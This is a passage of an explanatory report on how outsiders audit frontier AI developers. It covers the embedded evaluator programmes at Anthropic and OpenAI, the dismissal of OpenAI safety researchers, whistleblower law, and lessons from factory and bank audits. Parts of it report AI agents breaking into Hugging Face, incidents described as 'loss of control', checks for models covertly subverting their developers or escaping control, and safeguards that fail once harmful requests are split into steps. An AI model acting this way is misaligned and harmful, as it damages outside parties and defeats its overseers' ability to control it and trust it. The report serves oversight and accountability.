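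The internal data were better evidence, but they didn't establish the size of the effect. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. Lorica points out that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

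Access to private information also let METR disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August, and METR read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding is more useful than a general remark about safety culture because Anthropic can answer it with evidence.

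Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of the internal measurements it saw and what they mean.

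Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could also use it. METR can tell whether that is happening here, but readers can't tell from the published text.

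METR's finances raise a milder concern. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A reviewer that depends on this access has some reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it.

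### The records that AI agents leave

AI agents generate a large amount of text as they work, including their reasoning and messages to each other. A company that keeps this text has a much fuller record of its agents' actions than a factory has of its workers' actions.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit used such records to examine the agents' activity. They first had two days on site and later returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

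Interviews with OpenAI's staff could not have replaced these records. If agents work unobserved, no employee knows what they did until someone reads the log, so an auditor could interview every employee and learn nothing about it. The records can also show the order of events and which agents took part, details that even an honest witness might get wrong.

An agent's written reasoning needs more caution than a log of its actions. A log entry can prove that an agent sent a command, but the text the agent wrote beforehand may not reveal why. Outsiders still want to test whether such text is reliable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, lists among its questions whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to escape human control. In the earlier ranking of documents, written reasoning therefore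 belongs with the messages staff send while working, and the agent's command record belongs with automatic logs.

The amount of text is also a problem. Three people working eight hours a day for six days can read at most about 8,600 messages at a minute each. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details, were wrong or were overconfident.

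This weakness matters more for claims that something is absent from the records than for claims that it is present. If an AI agent points to a message in which another agent proposes an attack, a researcher can check by reading it, but if the agent reports that there are no other such messages, the researcher would have to search the rest of the records to be sure. Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". The investigators could still firmly establish particular events if they read the original records of them.

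The agents' records also leave out most of what managers did. They don't show who decided to run the agents under those conditions, whether an engineer warned against it, or what the company would have lost by waiting. Investigators need emails, minutes and interviews to answer these questions, with the difficulties those sources involve.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Agents' records could help test the claim about incidents, because each one should have left traces. They could not establish the claim about culture, since 80 incidents could result from reckless managers or from running a great many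 agents and recording every failure. Both claims are unproven allegations, but the lawsuit may produce better evidence about managers than the inquiry could, because each side in a US civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to such a programme, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish their conclusions.

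OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It had already worked with METR on an exercise that tested its monitoring of AI agents. Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the new terms. Anthropic's terms are considerably broader. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* summarises them from a Reuters report.

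| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems roughly equivalent to those the company's risk assessment teams use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
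| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and can report publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions |

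The difference in access affects which conclusions the evaluators can support. An evaluator who can look through a company's systems can choose her own sample and follow leads. One who sees only selected tests can judge those tests, but she didn't choose the sample, like the auditor whose plant picked out ten maintenance files for her. Transluce partly makes up for this by promising to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then see which questions remain unanswered, though a refusal doesn't prove that OpenAI has anything to hide.

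Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that some can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. Such messages can reveal what official records leave out, as the photograph that Boeing workers texted to one another did.

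OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is especially restrictive. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has not released. If it tests whether this model deceives its users, it can share the result with OpenAI and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but it can't publish the result, whether good or bad. The absence of findings about internal models from the public report is therefore not evidence that they are safe or unsafe. The committee will be much better informed than the public, so the arrangement could still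 improve safety at OpenAI even if outsiders can't tell whether it has.

The other organisations at OpenAI have different terms. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

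METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. It may be useful, but it would be hard to call it an audit.

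Some outside evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August report that covers chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. Readers who see that an independent evaluator has reviewed a company therefore need to know which terms applied.

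In both programmes, the company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the working conditions better than the balance of power, because a bank can't choose its examiner. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR obtained better terms, which suggests an evaluator can bargain, at least when the company needs a credible one.

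McCandlish described the work behind METR's November reports on Anthropic as separate from the embedded programme and said that it began well before the programme did. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were not due to start until early December. The announcements therefore establish what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, but not yet how much they find.

Some of the claims they plan to examine will be hard to confirm. Apollo, for example, plans to examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions) during internal use. Suppose such an attempt appears in one of every 10,000 transcripts. If Apollo examined 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. It would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of coming across one, and it would still have to recognise it.

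## Would employees of an AI developer tell an auditor about unsafe practice?

Many employees of frontier AI developers are willing to criticise their industry in public. An auditor could probably learn from them about conditions that most of them share, such as tight deadlines. They may be less willing to tell her about a specific unsafe practice, because describing it can reveal how the company builds its models, and they can lose their jobs for revealing that.

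### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, later resigned and warned publicly that some of his colleagues in the industry thought AI might wipe out humanity.

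Signing such a letter is much safer than talking to an auditor. The letter revealed no secrets, and no company could easily dismiss everyone who signed it. Coxon gave his warning as he left. But an employee who tells an auditor that his team switched off a monitoring system is one of only a few people who could have done so, and he has to keep working with the others.

AI researchers can also change jobs more easily than the space shuttle's booster engineers, who came to share their employer's view of risk partly because they had few other places to work. But many of the jobs open to AI researchers are at rival developers, which have their own secrets to protect. A researcher with a reputation for leaking could lose their current job and be turned down by rivals too.

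The companies say they want to hear about problems. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to pass serious concerns on. OpenAI has also run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called an OpenAI policy the most comprehensive public commitment by any frontier developer at the time. AIWI had discussed its assessment with OpenAI's leaders.

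A promise like this helps only if employees believe it. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. An employee who knows that the security team also investigates leaks may hesitate to use a reporting channel that leads to it.

An employee who holds shares in the company has another reason for caution. Suppose he would lose $2 million in shares if he were dismissed. If he thinks talking to an auditor carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost to him is $2,000. If he thinks the risk is 2%, it is $40,000, and he gains nothing for himself by talking.

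Rivalry between companies can keep even conscientious employees quiet. METR is examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, so employees of one may fear that what they say will accidentally reach the other, although METR says it takes confidentiality seriously. Employees who believe their own company is the most careful of the leading developers may also decide that a damaging report would make the world less safe by helping a more reckless competitor.

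### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

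All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand or control. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide their chains of thought, because people can check this text for signs of trouble. He says that OpenAI gave him permission to discuss his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

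METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the logs of the attack. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several people, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

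The reasons the three say they heard in person differ from what OpenAI has said publicly:

| Employee | Reason the employee reports | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | It did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out |
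| Wang | She opened an executive's email | It had no problem with her access itself |

Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for her work and failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported this immediately and told nobody what it contained.

OpenAI has said in general terms that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

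OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three dismissed employees are accused of mishandling or who received it. It may have good reasons, since describing a leak can reveal the same information again and former employees have some claim to privacy. But these reasons don't explain why, according to the three, it gave them no written account either. Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. He calls the dismissals "pretextual", meaning the stated reason was an excuse.

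Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, and had discussed his version with a board member. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. Both kept their jobs for some time afterwards, so disagreement alone did not lead to immediate dismissal. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

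The deleted messages are weak evidence for either side. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If most careful people there use them, a leaker and an innocent researcher would probably both have messages missing from their phones. The automatic deletion also destroyed records that might have proved the three innocent or guilty.

A comparison with other employees would be more informative. Balesni's claim would be more likely if OpenAI found that people outside the safety team had sent similar messages to outsiders and kept them on, and OpenAI's account would be more likely if it has dismissed people in unrelated jobs for the same conduct. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case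 doesn't help much, because a company that is strict about secrets might have dismissed him, and so might one that is hard on its safety staff.

### What colleagues could learn from the case

Wang said after her dismissal that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

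This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and the company's leaders reject its premise. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three on preserving outside scrutiny.

But the dismissals could make other employees less candid even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct and the three broke clear rules. Their colleagues know only that three people who worked on safety, one of them METR's main contact, lost their jobs over sensitive information. They don't know which act broke the rules. A cautious employee who can't tell a permitted conversation from a forbidden one will probably avoid both.

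A modest loss of candour would greatly reduce an auditor's chance of hearing about unsafe practice. Suppose 10 people in a department of 100 know that their team skips a safety test, and she interviews 20 people at random. If each interviewee who knows has a 20% chance of telling her, her chance of hearing about it is about 33% by the earlier formula. If the dismissals reduce each person's chance of speaking to 5%, her chance falls to about 10%. She would see nothing unusual, because most of the people she interviewed would have told her nothing in either case.

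In the letter they published on 8 October, the three also said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. In November, OpenAI instead named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, although Mother Jones notes that OpenAI itself described the planned assessment as narrower than METR had proposed. The company's willingness to admit evaluators is some evidence against the harshest reading of the dismissals, but it doesn't show that employees will speak freely to those evaluators.

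### Checking what insiders allege

Even when employees speak, an auditor can confirm some of their claims much more easily than others. In 2024, employees alleged that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its new framework for managing dangerous capabilities. According to a report carried by Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff. Many employees expected the model to pass, but were dismayed that the company seemed to treat the framework as an afterthought. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

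The allegation and the denial could both be true, since a team can run every planned test in a week if it works long hours. An auditor would do best to separate the claim into parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence that could settle it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took one week | Computer logs of the test runs, and the date of the model version tested | Whether a week was enough |
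| Staff complained at the time | Messages and meeting notes from before the launch | Whether their complaints were justified |
| OpenAI left out tests | The test plan, compared with the results on file | Whether the missing tests mattered |
| Testing was an afterthought | Records of when managers fixed the launch date, and what they would have done about a bad result | What the managers privately thought |

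The first part should be easy to settle if the company has kept the logs. She can also repeat the tests on the same version of the model with more time. If the longer tests found a serious danger that the original ones missed, that would be direct evidence that the week was too short. If they found nothing new, OpenAI's conclusion about the model was probably right, but that wouldn't show that its process was sound, since the employees had expected the model to pass anyway.

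The last part is a judgement about priorities. A launch date that managers fixed before the tests began would support that judgement, but many companies plan launches in advance and postpone them if something goes wrong. The auditor would learn more from several launches than from one. If OpenAI had delayed some of them because of test results, that would show that the tests influenced its decisions. If it had never delayed one, she would need to know whether any result had been bad enough to justify a delay.

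General accusations about a company's culture are harder still. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but not its own behaviour. They note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

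An auditor could check these examples by comparing the date staff discovered each incident with the date the company told those affected. The delays might be due to secrecy or to the time OpenAI needed to work out what its agents had done, and messages from those weeks could show which. To say that the culture as a whole is unusually bad, the auditor would also need the same dates from other developers and a count of the incidents OpenAI disclosed promptly. The article is advocacy, so its examples are selective, but each is specific enough for OpenAI to refute with a document if it is wrong.

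### Talking to evaluators inside the company

The new programmes for embedded evaluators have their own rules about contact with staff. OpenAI's protocols include a section on "Employee discussions and attestation", in which an attestation is a formal statement by the company confirming something an evaluator has learned.

Under the terms for Apollo Research, OpenAI approves a list of employees the evaluators may talk to. NPR reports that if somebody who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

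The rule on approaches is a serious obstacle for a frightened employee, because he can't sound out an evaluator in confidence unless he is already on the list. If an engineer who isn't on it sees a colleague disable a monitor and asks to talk, the evaluator must tell the company before the engineer can explain why. A company could defend the rule as a way to protect trade secrets. The rule would do little harm to an engineer with a routine technical question, but it does the most harm to someone who wants to report what his managers would prefer to keep quiet.

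If OpenAI attests to an embarrassing fact that an employee told Apollo, readers can be fairly sure it is true, since the company had no reason to invent it. If OpenAI declines, the terms Mowshowitz quotes let Apollo say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know something was missing, but not whether OpenAI had refused because the claim was false, secret or damaging.

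Apollo can't publish a claim on an employee's word alone, so what employees say is useful mainly as a lead. For example, if an employee says that a monitor was off on a particular night, Apollo can look for the gap in the records and publish that. But there may be no record of a manager laughing at a warning.

Anthropic's rules for METR are more open. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), its staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. They may not share information that is closed to METR, such as model architecture. This general permission removes much of an employee's uncertainty about confidentiality, because he doesn't have to decide whether METR counts as an outsider.

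The exception for architecture could still matter. The three people whom OpenAI dismissed were worried about designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could probably tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable, and METR could test this. But the employee might not be allowed to explain the change that caused it.

In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, NDTV reports. Private interviews would help employees who don't want their managers to hear them, though they would still have to trust METR not to reveal their identity through its follow-up questions. Korbak has called for companies to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors. Such rules would also help the company, because it could punish real leaks without frightening staff who had followed the rules.

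### What the law protects

An employer's permission to speak is different from legal protection. The company can withdraw its permission, and an employee who thinks the company has punished him for speaking may have to show that the law covers what he did.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, or from using contracts or policies to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a wider group of people and has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

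| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors and former employees |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |
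| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Is a private auditor on the list? | No | Not as such, though an employer can appoint an outside firm to run its reporting channel |

SB 53 leaves gaps even for reports to the government. It would normally cover a safety researcher, but it might not cover an engineer who runs the computers, who could be the first to notice that somebody has disabled a monitor. California's general whistleblower law does cover the engineer, but mainly for reports of law-breaking made to public authorities or to people in the company who can deal with it. A practice can be dangerous without breaking any law or posing the kind of mass-casualty risk that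 SB 53 describes.

The EU directive is broader, but an employee in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it. It protects people who report breaches of the law, so it offers little protection to a researcher who thinks a lawful model design is unwise.

Neither law clearly protects an ordinary conversation with a private evaluator such as METR or Apollo. If an employee told an evaluator and the attorney general the same facts about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would protect only the disclosure to the attorney general. Korbak's job included talking to METR, and he says OpenAI dismissed him over those conversations. If he is right, SB 53's list of protected recipients would not obviously help him.

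OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that employees may report to government agencies, including the office of California's attorney general. But ITPro reports that the attorney general is now suing the company, so an employee who gives that office evidence would be helping OpenAI's opponent in court. He might find it easier to tell an evaluator who works on site, even though the law protects him less if he does.

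## What would make an audit of an AI developer find more, and what could it then claim?

An auditor can't remove every reason employees have for keeping quiet. But whoever sets up the audit can decide who chooses and pays her, how long she stays, and what she may check for herself. The best evidence on these choices comes from factories, where researchers have compared large numbers of audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

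Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested how accurate these reports were and whether different incentives would improve them.

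Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The other rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors had presumably reported readings they never took.

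The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
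- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the old system's audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. These audits missed especially many violations of the limit on particles in the air. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke this limit, but the audits cited only 7% for it.

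Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, presumably because plant operators expected the regulator to learn the truth. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that emissions fell by 28%, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared the same firm's reports under each. The improvement therefore didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant had no say in their pay. This suggests that a company doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest by hiring an evaluator with a good reputation.

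The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They also think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-checks. And if nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

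Re-checking works best against auditors who cheat often. If each reading has a 20% chance of a second visit, the engineers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten invented readings, but only a 20% chance of repeating a single invented one.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors its official policy in 2015. An AI regulator would find this policy harder to adopt, because 42 audit firms took part in the experiment's first year and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI also both chose their own embedded evaluators. Repeating a sample of the auditors' work would be easier, at least for tests of models, since a second team can run the same test on the same model. Interviews are harder to repeat, because by the second one the employee has already committed to an answer and may have discussed it with colleagues.

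### Which auditors record more problems

Other features of an audit seem to matter less than they did in Gujarat, but are easier to change. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The statistical model accounted for lasting differences between suppliers, so the results don't simply reflect some factories being worse than others.

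| Feature of the audit | Recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all female, compared with all male | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, compared with all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken seven more training courses | About 15% more |
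| The visit is unannounced | About 3% more, possibly by chance |

Unannounced visits had a surprisingly small effect, given how often reviewers recommend them after a scandal. Arriving without notice may help a great deal in finding some problems, such as locked exits, and very little in finding others, such as missing paperwork. A count that treats every violation alike would hide this.

The study also counts only the violations that auditors recorded. An inexperienced auditor who writes down every missing sign could record more violations than a colleague who concentrates on the one violation that might kill someone. The finding about payment is still fairly convincing, because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which measured actual conditions directly. The finding about female auditors is harder to apply elsewhere. Short and colleagues don't know what causes it, and they note that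 women probably made up most of the workforce in these factories. Perhaps the workers found it easier to talk to other women.

Auditors also recorded fewer violations on each successive visit to the same supplier, at least over the first four. Compared with the first visit, they recorded about one fewer on the second and nearly three fewer on the fourth. The suppliers may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for. Readers would face the same question if auditors found fewer problems at an AI developer each year.

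### Auditors who stay

An auditor who works at a site all year sees more than one who visits for a week, but she may grow closer to the people she audits. Nuclear plants and large banks in the United States have both had auditors who work on site year-round.

The inspectors the NRC stationed at Davis-Besse had access to good evidence of the corrosion but lacked the training to understand it. This fits the finding about training in the factory audits. An embedded evaluator who reads thousands of messages about a model's design would have a similar problem if she couldn't tell which designs are dangerous.

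The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns a permanent team of examiners to each large, complex financial firm it supervises. One examiner, Carmen Segarra, concluded that Goldman Sachs had inadequate policies on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, and she sued, claiming that it had dismissed her because of this conclusion (Bernstein, *N.Y. Fed Moves to Seal Documents in Ex-Bank Examiner’s Suit*).

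Segarra had also recorded conversations at work. In an extract from PBS, she offers to say that the bank has "a very poor policy" but adds that professionally she can't agree, because in her view the document isn't a policy at all. Someone who read only the milder wording would not know that an examiner thought the bank had no real policy.

The New York Fed (2014) rejected her allegations. It said it had dismissed her purely for her performance, that she had worked there for less than seven months with no earlier experience as an examiner, and that she had demanded $7 million to settle. It also said senior colleagues had taken her concerns seriously and passed them on, but that the facts didn't support her. A district court had ruled against her, and she was appealing at the time.

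The recording is good evidence of what Segarra said, but it can't show whether her colleagues were too close to the bank. They could have had the same conversation whether they were softening a finding to please the bank or correcting a beginner's exaggeration. The court's ruling doesn't settle this either, since an employer can lawfully dismiss someone whose criticism is right. The most useful check would be for an outsider to read the bank's policy.

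After the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president commissioned a report on weaknesses in its supervision from a professor, David Beim, and used his recommendations in a reform that began in 2011. The Fed put senior officers in charge of the supervision teams, which now had 12 to 40 people, and says it regularly rotates staff to keep them independent. Segarra's dispute took place while these changes were new, so it is poor evidence of whether they worked.

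One drawback of rotation is that a new examiner has to learn how the firm works. In the factory audits, a returning auditor was associated with only 4% fewer recorded violations, which suggests that familiarity does a little harm. An AI developer could therefore reasonably keep a permanent team and ask a different organisation to repeat part of the team's work every year.

Bank examiners at the New York Fed also have a legal right to any document they request from a bank, while a private evaluator embedded at an AI company has only the access that the company agreed to.

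### Do tougher methods make staff less candid?

Surprise inspections and demands for records could make employees warier in interviews. No study cited here measures this effect directly, but the earlier model of silent interviewees shows what the auditor would have to gain to offset it.

In the earlier example of an AI team that skips a safety test, the auditor had a 33% chance of hearing about it from her interviews. If tougher methods halved each person's willingness to talk, her chance would fall to 18%. But if those methods also let her compare the test plan with the computer logs, and this check had a 60% chance of exposing the problem by itself, her overall chance would rise to 67%. The tougher methods would improve on the original 33% as long as the check had more than about an 18% chance of exposing the problem.

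This applies only to problems that leave a record. For other problems, the auditor makes staff less candid and gains nothing in return. She can limit the loss of candour by being strict with the company but gentle with individuals. Staff have little reason to resent a request for every log from the past year, especially if she makes it at every audit. They have more reason to fear interview methods designed to catch them out, such as the strategic use of evidence. She should probably save those for specific allegations.

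### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. Outside experts with access to confidential information would check companies' claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole company instead of a single model.

They want this wider scope because an auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it, which they call an abstraction error. For example, she might find that a developer's best-known model has good safeguards, while its staff use a more capable internal model with weaker ones. Or she might test a model correctly in March, and the company might then give it access to new tools in April. A component that is safe alone can also be dangerous in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation carries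 them out once software breaks them into small steps.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main evidence | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system from outside, company statements, a few interviews about who is responsible for what | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
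| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Repeated company tests, decision records, interviews in safety, security, policy and product teams | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, any relevant employee, internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
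| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

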